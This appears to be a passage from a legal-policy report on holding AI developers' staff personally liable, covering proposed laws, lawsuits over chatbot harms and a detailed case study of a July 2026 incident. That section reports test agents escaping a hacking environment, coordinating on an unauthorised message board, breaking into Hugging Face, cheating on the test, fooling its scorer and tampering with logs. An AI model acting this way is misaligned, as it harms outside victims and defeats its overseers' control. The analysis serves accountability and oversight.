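*Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, who heads the AI-risk campaign group the Future of Life Institute, recommends liability that is "strict and in some cases personal criminal" for systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy (chapter *How to not build AGI*). A developer would face ordinary fault-based liability instead if it showed that its system lacked one of these properties or was safe and controllable enough. A self-driving car would qualify for fault-based liability because it is autonomous but narrow. Judges could also order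 developers to stop clearly dangerous work.

Aguirre hopes that companies will not build fully general and autonomous systems until they can control them, "given that their own leadership are the parties at risk". However, his list of key provisions includes only strict, joint and several liability, under which an injured person can recover the full damages from any one of those responsible, and does not mention personal criminal liability. If he wants both, he would need to separate them, because combining strict liability with a long prison sentence would raise the constitutional problem in *DeCoster*. He regards liability as a quick measure and thinks comprehensive regulation must eventually be the main safeguard.

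The US government has chosen a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump characterised as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

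- internal controls on its models, including controls to stop them hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing. The accord also makes no named officer answerable if the controls fail. It imposes no penalty on committee members who ignore an auditor's warning, although shareholders might be able to sue them for neglecting their duties as directors. Independent directors are a poor substitute for an executive who decides on individual releases, because they do not make those decisions and usually have other jobs.

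The accord could still help a future regulator. An auditor's report to a board committee is evidence of what the directors knew and when. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A legislature that codified the steps could require each company to name a senior officer responsible for each layer.

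### A responsibility map for a frontier developer

The table shows how a frontier developer might divide responsibility under a law modelled on the British regime.

| Area | Who answers | What she answers for | Reasonable steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Chief scientist | Which models the company trains and when it pauses a run | Set limits in advance and check the model's abilities during training |
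| Testing | Head of safety testing | Whether the tests cover known dangers and the right people see the results | Report failures in writing and object if time or staff are too short |
| Security | Chief information security officer | Keeping agents inside their test environments and thieves out | Monitor connections and have experts attack the defences |
| Release | Chief technology officer | Putting a model into use, inside or outside the company | Read the test report, question it, and delay or restrict the model if necessary |
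| Budgets and gaps | Chief executive | Money and time for every area, and any task missing from the map | Answer objections and update the map when jobs change |

Release includes internal use, as in Slabe's proposed offence. The map of responsibilities must also match the power each manager actually has. If the head of safety testing cannot delay a release, she should answer only for the quality of her tests and for reporting the results. Otherwise, a company might give the title to someone junior who would take the blame. British regulators can refuse to approve such an appointment, but no American authority has that power over frontier developers.

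Suppose the testers need four weeks to examine the office agent that later attacks the hospital. The chief executive gives them one week because she wants to launch before a competitor. The head of safety testing sends her and the chief technology officer a memo saying that a week is too short to find out what the agent does when something blocks it. The chief technology officer reads the memo and approves the release anyway.

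The regulator would have a strong case against the chief technology officer, who could have delayed the release or shipped the agent without access to outside networks. It would also have a case against the chief executive, because she set the timetable and did not respond to the objection. The head of safety testing is probably safe from liability because she took the steps open to her. The chief information security officer probably is too, since the agent was running on a customer's computers and not in a test environment. The engineers who ran the shortened tests are not on the map and do not answer for the release.

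If the head of safety testing had instead reported that the tests were complete, she would be the easiest of the three to penalise. The chief technology officer would then have to explain why she believed that four weeks of testing had been finished in one week.

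## Civil suits, professional licences and who pays

A regulator's fine would not compensate the hospital that the office agent attacked, so the hospital would have to sue the company, its chief technology officer, the engineers who built the agent, or several of them.

### When an employee is personally liable

An employee, even one who runs the company, is liable for the company's tort only if the claimant shows that she took part in it herself, that she owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury.

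A director who orders something can count as taking part in the harm that results. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman in a housing complex put up outdoor lights after a burglary. The directors of the owners' association made her disconnect them, and an intruder attacked her that night. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the directors personally. It said directors can be liable if they authorised the harmful conduct, or if they knew or should have known of a danger under their control and carelessly did nothing.

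A chief technology officer who approves a release after reading about the danger is in much the same position as those directors, and so is an engineer who carelessly removes the control that keeps an agent inside its customer's network. An engineer who only improved the agent's ability to work with spreadsheets, however, has not taken part in the break-in.

The duty of care depends partly on the kind of loss. People generally owe a duty not to injure others physically through their own carelessness, but courts are more reluctant to make employees pay for purely financial harm. In *United States Liability Insurance Co. v. Haidinger-Hayes* (1970), the California Supreme Court refused to hold a company's president personally liable for carelessness that had cost an insurer money. The hospital's claim against the officer might therefore fail if it is only for lost income. A patient who suffered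 a stroke because doctors could not see her records would have a better claim.

A lawsuit from April 2026 shows how these rules might apply to junior staff. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces part of the complaint, which a woman filed as Jane Doe. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system closed her ex-boyfriend's ChatGPT account in August 2025 after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human reviewer looked at the account the next day, decided the closure was a mistake and restored it. The account included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". Doe says the man then used ChatGPT to harass her. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced charges over bomb threats and an assault.

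If this is true, the reviewer plainly took part in restoring the account. It is less clear that she owed Doe a duty, because American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court made an exception for therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable victim, but a content reviewer does not treat the users whose accounts she reviews. Doe could answer that the reviewer did more than fail to help, because she gave a dangerous man his account back. Doe would then have to prove that he would have done less harm without it.

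Doe also alleges that she reported the man to OpenAI in November 2025, and that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing. That may be the worse failure, but it is harder to blame on one person. The reviewer's decision can be traced to her through records, whereas it may have been nobody's particular job to follow up Doe's report.

### Suits that name people at AI companies

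Several claimants have named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Matthew and Maria Raine sued after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself following long conversations with ChatGPT. Edelson PC's amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* names Altman along with ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors. California allows claimants to sue unidentified people and add their names later, for instance after the company hands over its records. The Raines accuse Altman of rushing out GPT-4o without enough safety testing, an allegation about his own conduct and not just his position.

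In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate the Raines' suit with eleven others (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). It also paused arguments over whether the complaints were legally sufficient until a judge took over the coordinated cases. The order decided nothing about Altman. In May, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) listed unresolved basic questions, including whether a chatbot is a product or a service. The answer matters more to the company than to Altman, because strict product liability generally applies to businesses that make or sell a product. A claimant suing an individual would probably need to prove negligence or something worse.

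A federal court has also refused to halt a suit against Altman. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. The defendants include Altman, certain employees and investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). They asked the court to dismiss the case because the mother's estate was already suing in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, because the two suits raised different enough questions. He did not rule on whether Altman had personally done anything wrong.

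The founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, came closer to a ruling about them personally. Megan Garcia sued them, the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. She alleged that the founders had "personally coded and designed" much of the model. They replied that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia conceded that it had none under the ordinary rules, but argued that they were the company's alter egos, meaning they had dominated it so completely and misused it so badly that the court should disregard the legal separation between them and the company.

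In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), kept the founders in the case for the time being. It found that Garcia's allegations "conceivably could support" her theory, and the founders had not filed evidence against it. The court gave her time to gather evidence and allowed the founders to renew their objection to jurisdiction after 90 days. It had not finally decided whether it had jurisdiction over them or whether they were liable. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, therefore overstates the order when it describes it as establishing jurisdiction over the founders because of their personal involvement in the product.

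The founders raised the same objection in Texas. MLex's *Character.AI co-founders seek dismissal from chatbot child safety litigation in Texas* (2025) quotes Shazeer's argument that the families had shown no connection between him and the state. According to *Character.AI Founders, Families, Debate Jurisdiction In Chatbot Suit* (Mealey's, 2025), the families, like Garcia, answered that the founders were the company's alter egos.

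In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case, as Duffy reported for CNN. They also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties did not publish the terms, so it is unclear whether either founder paid anything himself.

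New suits continue to name Altman. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports an October 2026 suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, who died after stopping her epilepsy medicine. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for stopping it. OpenAI had not yet answered in court. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats a former colleague's accusation that Altman was "creating chaos". Such evidence may persuade a jury that he managed the company badly, but the claimant must still connect him to the decisions that led to the injury.

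As of early December 2026, no reported ruling holds an officer or employee of a frontier developer personally liable for harm that an AI system caused. In May 2026, a jury rejected Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI and Altman (Bennett, 2026, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but those claims did not allege an injury from ChatGPT.

Some claimants sue only the company, as Ashley St. Clair did over sexualised images that an xAI chatbot made of her, a case Stone (2026) describes in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*. When the company is rich, adding its chief executive brings publicity and perhaps a quicker settlement, but seldom more money. Suing individuals could matter more in a case like Garcia's. She alleged that Google's $2.7 billion licensing deal, under which it rehired the founders, left behind "a shell of a company". If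 a developer really has been left with few assets, the people who ran it may be able to pay more in damages than the company can.

### Licences and malpractice

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) that the law should regulate engineers before a product harms anyone. She would require a licence to build commercial AI systems, as states do for practising medicine. Engineers would develop technical standards for different fields and discipline colleagues who broke them. Sharma argues that engineers often know how to build a safer system but work for companies that tell them not to. A licensed engineer could reply that she would lose the right to practise if she followed such an instruction.

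Licensed engineers in other fields can lose the right to practise after disasters. Two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people. Missouri revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, the engineer responsible for the structural design, and Daniel Duncan, his project engineer. Gillum argued that he had left the work to Duncan, but this did not excuse him.

Software engineers have shown little interest in licences. The American body that sets engineering examinations introduced one for software in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 candidates had taken it. Few jobs required the licence, and states commonly exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products. That exemption covers almost everyone at a frontier developer, so a licensing law for AI would have to remove it.

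Licensing would usually bring malpractice liability, under which courts judge professionals by the customs of their profession. This can be more lenient than ordinary negligence, under which a court can find a whole industry careless. One court, for example, held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, even though carrying them was not standard practice. A doctor who does what competent doctors do is normally not liable, even if a jury would have preferred something else. If the same rule applied to AI engineers, following their profession's customs would be a defence even if those customs were lax.

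Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, argued in *Software as a Profession* (2020) that software developers should be treated as professionals, because society depends on their work and they cannot agree on a single right way to do it. Malpractice law fits such a field because it allows several approaches above a minimum level of competence. But in *AI Malpractice* (2024), he thought strict liability was more appropriate for AI for now, because society could still manage without much of it. Malpractice law might later apply to questions that need professional judgment, and ordinary negligence to those on which experts agree.

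Only part of the work at a frontier developer has a settled standard of care. Leading companies routinely test new models for hacking ability before release, so an expert witness could say with some confidence that skipping the tests was incompetent. The witness would find it harder to say how strong a test environment must be, or which result should stop a release. The break-ins by three companies' agents in the summer of 2026 suggest either that no adequate custom existed or that nobody followed it.

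Corporate secrecy makes this worse. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the companies' safety practices as highly opaque and contrasts them with aviation, where software standards require a documented trail from design to testing. It also points out that voluntary standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, can influence what American courts consider reasonable care. That helps a claimant in a negligence case. In a malpractice case, however, she would have to prove what engineers customarily do, and most people with that knowledge work for the defendant or its few competitors.

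Sharma would answer that a profession creates its standards after it organises, so waiting for agreement gets the order wrong. This is a fair point about licensing, which could start with basic training and a duty to report dangers. It is less persuasive about malpractice, where Choi's caution seems right, because the first engineers in court would be judged by customs that were still forming. However, the threat of losing a licence has one clear advantage over damages, because an employer cannot bear that penalty for the engineer.

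### How employers and insurers take over the cost

Section 2802 of California's Labor Code requires employers to reimburse employees for losses, including damages, that result directly from doing their jobs. Employees cannot sign away this right to indemnification. It applies even if they were following unlawful instructions from their employer, unless they believed at the time that the instructions were unlawful.

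Many large AI developers are Delaware corporations. Delaware law allows a company to pay an officer's or employee's legal costs, settlements, judgments and criminal fines if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed that she was not acting against the company's interests. In a criminal case, she must also have had no reasonable cause to think her conduct was unlawful. The company can pay her lawyers during the case, but an officer must first promise to repay the money if she turns out not to qualify.

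Companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance. One part pays a director or officer when the company cannot, for instance in bankruptcy, and another reimburses the company for indemnifying them. These policies exclude deliberate crime and fraud, but typically only after a final judgment establishes the wrongdoing. An insurer may therefore pay for years of defence, and for a settlement reached before any court decides what the officer did.

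The policies also commonly exclude claims for physical injury. A suit like the Raines' would more naturally fall under the company's general liability policy, which usually covers employees for their work. Since January 2026, however, American insurers have had standard wording they can add to such policies to exclude injuries from generative AI. California law also bars insurers from covering an insured person's own wilful wrongdoing, or the punitive damages a court may add for especially bad conduct.

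### A $10 million judgment

Suppose a patient suffers permanent brain damage because the office agent blocked access to her hospital records. She sues the engineer who carelessly misconfigured the agent's network controls, and wins $10 million. The engineer has $1 million in savings. The engineer's employer has insurance that covers the claim, but must pay the first $2 million itself. The table shows who would have to pay in this case and in three variations.

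| Situation | Engineer | Employer | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless engineer, solvent employer | $0 | $2 million | $8 million |
| The policy excludes AI injuries | $0 | $10 million | $0 |
| The employer is bankrupt, with $3 million of cover left | $7 million | $0 | $3 million |
| The engineer sabotaged the controls for private reasons | $10 million | $0 | $0 |

In the first situation, the judgment against the engineer costs her nothing. Her employer loses $2 million, which is less than two hours' income for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue. The insurer may raise the premium or insist on better network controls, either of which could improve safety more than the judgment does. But the patient could have produced the same effects by suing only the employer.

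The engineer still has reasons to be careful. Lawyers may question her for days about her old messages, future employers can look up the case, and her current employer can fire her. Her employer could also, in theory, try to recover the money from her. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), the House of Lords allowed such a claim against a lorry driver who had reversed into his father. British insurers were so embarrassed by the result that they agreed not to use the rule in ordinary cases.

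The engineer faces serious financial risk only in the last two situations, which are also the worst for the patient. She can pay at most $1 million. A mistake that ruins the careless engineer at the bankrupt start-up costs an equally careless engineer at a large company nothing, so the burden depends more on the employer's finances than on the engineer's fault.

A legislature that wants individuals to bear a financial penalty themselves can forbid their employer to pay it. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act bars employers from paying fines imposed on their employees for bribery, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has a similar rule for its fines on individuals. An engineer who had to pay $50,000 herself would lose more than one whose employer covered $10 million. It would be fairer to apply such a rule to fines for serious fault than to damages, because an injured person needs the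 employer's money to be compensated.

### What officers owe their own company

Senior officers can also be liable to the company itself. In Delaware, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring serious legal and safety risks, and must respond to its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The board had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety.

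The Delaware Court of Chancery held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that officers owe a duty of oversight, as directors do, but usually only for the areas they run. Shareholders had alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, ignored warnings of widespread sexual harassment. Under that rule, a frontier developer's head of security would have to report signs that AI agents were escaping their test environments, but would not normally have to investigate the company's finances.

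The duty is much harder to breach than the British rule of reasonable steps, though the two sound similar. Shareholders must prove bad faith, such as consciously ignoring a warning, and carelessness is not enough. They also sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the hospital or its patients. They must usually first ask the board to bring the claim or show why asking would be pointless, and the case against Fairhurst eventually failed at this step.

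Still, this is one of the few civil cases in which indemnification is limited. Delaware generally does not let a company pay an officer's damages or settlement when the company is suing her, even if shareholders bring the suit on its behalf, because it would be paying itself. Insurers can pay instead, as they did when Boeing's directors settled a suit over their oversight of the 737 MAX for $237.5 million in 2021.

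### Bills aimed at developers

Some legislators and campaigners would rather change the rules for suing AI developers than target the developers' staff. However, a bill aimed at companies can also cover individuals, depending on how it defines "developer".

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, including any that killed at least 100 people, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused more than $1 billion of property damage. Developers that contributed to the same model would be jointly and severally liable, and a developer that paid could seek a share from the others.

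The bill defines a developer as a "person" that conducted or directed a very large training run and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. It also includes anyone who controls such a developer by having "day-to-day managerial authority" over how models are built, tested or released, which seems to cover a chief executive who decides on releases. The bill exempts passive investors and individual board members without such authority, which would be odd if it applied only to companies. Read literally, the definition might even cover an engineer who "conducted" a training run. If the drafters meant to make only companies liable, they should exclude employees explicitly, because otherwise an engineer could be strictly liable for a billion-dollar disaster however careful she had been.

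The ARCH Act also voids contracts that require anyone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer. The clause is evidently meant to stop developers from passing liability to customers. Dickinson Wright quotes one AI provider's commercial terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. But an insurance policy is also a contract to indemnify, and insurers are not frontier developers. Read literally, the clause would void the insurance of the company and of any executive who counted as a developer, although the company could still indemnify the executive itself. This is probably a drafting mistake, since it would leave victims with less money to collect.

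Representative Trahan released a draft of her CLAIM Act on October 7, 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm. That would help the hospital, which has no contract with the developer. Neither Wu nor Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, mentions claims against staff. As with the Hawley–Murphy bill, whether such claims are possible will depend on the definition of "developer".

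Illinois' SB 3444 would instead limit developers' liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) says it would protect a frontier developer from suits over "critical harms" if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion, so the bill would cover many of the disasters that trigger strict liability under the ARCH Act. Because it would not cover smaller harms, a careless developer could be liable for a single death but protected from suits over 100 deaths.

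The description of SB 3444 does not mention employees. If the liability shield covered only the company, the families of a hundred victims could still sue an engineer whose carelessness contributed to the deaths. Her employer might then have to indemnify her, and so pay damages from which the shield was meant to protect it. If it refused or went bankrupt, she would have to pay damages for which the company itself was not liable. A legislature that limits a developer's liability for negligence should therefore give the developer's employees at least the same protection.

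## The rules applied to the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI told them to. OpenAI later published two accounts of the incident and let outside researchers investigate, so there is unusually good evidence on the questions a court would have to decide about the people involved.

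New criminal offences could not apply to this break-in, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people under laws passed after they acted. The comparison therefore assumes that each proposed rule was already in force. In its accounts of the break-in, OpenAI does not name the staff involved or accuse any of them of a crime.

### The warnings before the break-in

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its customers' versions. The test took place in a closed environment intended to keep the models off the internet. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. He said roughly 1,200 of them joined an unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats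 From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Warnings had been appearing for six weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the earliest to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report describes two more. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After another alert on July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and told the service's maker about the flaw they had used.

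OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. But the staff who answered the June alert had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests.

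Several people could probably have stopped the agents, including the staff on call in June and whoever approved the restart in July. But OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop or restart a run, which suggests staff were unsure in July who had that authority. It now expects staff responding to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

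Most of this evidence comes from the company itself. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's premises studying the agents' behaviour. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from July 7 to July 13, which leaves out all the earlier warnings. The investigators found that the agents worked out how to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to fool the scoring system. This supports OpenAI's claim that no human directed the attack, but it does little to show which employees should have prevented it.

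The Office of Representative Casar asked in a letter when OpenAI could have halted the incident and whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked about an OpenAI employee's remark in *Time* magazine about "related incidents" inside the company. Such a remark might lead a prosecutor to better evidence, but it would not prove what any particular executive knew.

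### Disclosure, and the Australian case

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved and told Hugging Face. It told the public on July 21. On July 28, OpenAI revealed that the agents had also compromised accounts on other platforms, according to a letter from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

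OpenAI therefore admitted its role within about a day of discovering it. The public learned much more about the earlier warnings on August 26, when the company released its technical report and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted them.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the listed incidents involve death or injury, but the list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs might qualify. If so, it is unclear when the 15 days began, because on-call staff learned of the message board in June but leaders learned only later what it meant.

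The access to an Australian Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system, raises a question about disclosure that is separate from blame for the intrusion. Reuters reported on September 29, in a story Johnson links to, that OpenAI's models had accessed Australian government systems. Suppose an engineer finds an intrusion like this in old logs and tells her manager, who keeps it quiet for a month to avoid disturbing a product launch. The manager did not cause the intrusion but deliberately withheld news of it from the victim. That decision would be much easier to prove than recklessness about what an agent might do. The same delay might be innocent if the manager spent the month working out whose systems the agent had entered.

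A perjury rule would not cover the manager's silence unless she also signed a false certificate. SB 53's deadline binds the company, not her. To penalise her, a legislature would need to give a named officer a personal duty to report, with a deadline that runs from the day the officer learns of the intrusion.

### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

In 1986, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's ban on accessing computers without authorisation to obtain information. It did so partly to protect people who access someone else's files by mistake.

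The difficulty in the Hugging Face case is the word "intentionally". OpenAI's staff intended the agents to stay inside the test environment and attack practice targets there. Justice Department policy, as Johnson quotes it, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised "at the time of the defendant's conduct". An engineer who started the test earlier in the week did not know that the agents would enter Hugging Face's servers that weekend.

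Some lawyers think a prosecution is possible anyway. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Ballard Spahr, argues that a company could be reckless if it gives a highly capable model a hacking task, disables the safeguards and leaves it an indirect link to the internet. It came out on August 3, before OpenAI disclosed the details of the earlier warnings. Those details would make recklessness easier to argue. But recklessness in the Act concerns the damage, and the prosecutor must still prove that the access was intentional, which disabling a safeguard does not do.

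Their precedents have the same weakness. Both defendants deliberately sent software to other people's machines, whereas OpenAI's staff had tried to keep their agents away from other people's computers. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers and disabled many of them. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended the damage, but he had designed the program to enter computers on which he had no account. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, a court let a driver sue over a software update that Porsche had deliberately sent to his car and that caused unintended damage.

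The case would be stronger against someone who watched the agents attack Hugging Face and let them continue. OpenAI says it did not connect its agents with the break-in until a week after it ended.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to access computers illegally. This could lead to more investigations, but an order cannot change what the statute requires prosecutors to prove.

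Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told senators on September 30 that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, the result "would read like a criminal indictment". He was right that the agents' actions were serious, but his substitution adds the missing element, a human who decided to break in. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a congressional event two weeks later warned against assuming that a developer has criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

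Ohm recognised this difficulty and concentrated on changing civil law. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he suggested amending the Act so that people could sue developers and deployers over an agent's cyberattack. The Act already lets victims sue, but only over a violation, so they have the same difficulty proving intent as a prosecutor. Ohm's amendment would help them only if it also lowered the intent requirement for agents. He also proposed strict liability for serious injury and death and, Liu reports, for damage to critical infrastructure. That would have made little difference to Hugging Face, which lost data and control of some servers, unless its servers counted as critical infrastructure.

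### The California lawsuits

California's computer-crime law may fit the break-in better, because it covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes" someone's computer to be accessed. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under this law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the defendants are two organisations, OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. LASST wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and is not asking for damages.

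LASST also relies on California's AB 316, which prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy but does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents would do. LASST alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

Another obstacle is that LASST was not the victim. Hugging Face indicated that it would not take legal action, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), so LASST is suing through the state's unfair competition law. A private claimant under that law must normally show that it lost money or property, but the state's Attorney General does not have to. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that Attorney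 General Rob Bonta filed his own suit against OpenAI in November, arguing that a lack of safeguards led to the hack.

### What a court would have to find about four people

Suppose that at a company in OpenAI's position, an engineer sets up the test environment, another employee is responsible for monitoring, a head of security handles incidents, and an executive approves the run. The table shows the main facts that a prosecutor, regulator or claimant would have to prove against each of them. It assumes a certificate like the one in SB 1047, a crime that requires recklessness, and a duty modelled on the British rules for bank managers.

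| Role | False certificate | Reckless development | Senior manager duty | Civil suit by the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who set up the environment | She signed it, or knowingly helped the signer to lie | She knew the agents might well escape and attack outsiders, and ran an unjustifiable risk | Does not apply to her post | She built the environment carelessly, owed the victim a duty of care and caused its loss |
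| Person responsible for monitoring | She signed or knowingly supported a claim that monitors covered the tests when they did not | She knew the unmonitored tests were dangerous and unjustifiably left them that way | If the law covers her post, she did not take reasonable steps to close or report the gap | She owed a duty of care, and careful monitoring would have prevented the loss |
| Head of security | She certified that the agents were contained, knowing they had escaped | She knew they could probably escape again and unjustifiably let the tests restart | She did not take reasonable steps to get warnings to the people who could act | She took part in the restart, breached a duty of care and caused the loss |
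| Executive who approved the run | She certified compliance, knowing of a breach | She knew of the danger and approved the run without adequate justification | She did not ask what a competent executive would have asked | She approved the run, should have seen the danger, owed a duty of care and caused the loss |

The engineer's liability would depend largely on when she did the work. OpenAI says it had tested its environment and the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws. If so, even carelessness would be hard to prove against the engineer who first built it. A claimant's expert might still ask why an environment for testing agents' hacking needed a connection to a shared software service. OpenAI says the agents needed it to install software packages. An engineer who rebuilt that service after July 5 would have a weaker defence, because she would know that agents had already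 got past it.

A claimant suing the person responsible for monitoring would have to prove that the monitors available in early July would have caught the agents in time. OpenAI says that its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was describing the system it had deployed by late August, after improving its monitors with hindsight. The claimant would also have to show that the defendant chose which tests to monitor. Managers may have refused the defendant's request for enough computing power to cover them all.

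If the head of security did not know about the message board, she was not reckless about it. A regulator applying the senior manager duty would ask why she did not know, given that her own department's staff may have seen the board on June 27. Taking a compromised service offline and revoking the agents' credentials are substantial precautions, and they would count in her favour. The regulator would have to show that a reasonable head of security would also have asked what the agents had been doing before the service failed, and kept the tests closed until she had an answer.

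The executive would probably argue that the risk was justified, because a test with every safeguard switched on would not measure a model's full ability. That is a good reason to disable the filters that block hacking, but it does not explain why nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning, since monitoring would not have changed their scores. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the executive knew the monitors were off.

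Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks of every test with reduced safeguards, the containment measures they are relying on, and who approved the decision. They suggest that a company can use this record to defend itself against an accusation of recklessness. The record would also help an executive who had been careful, but a prosecutor could use it to identify and charge one who had approved a test despite the evidence she had.

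Some other rules would require the prosecutor to prove less. Knowing that the agents could hack would satisfy the mental element of the developer's offence in the AI Agent Accountability Act, and the purpose of the test was to measure that ability. The responsible officer doctrine could make even an executive who knew nothing liable, if a suitable offence existed.

### Knowledge divided among many people

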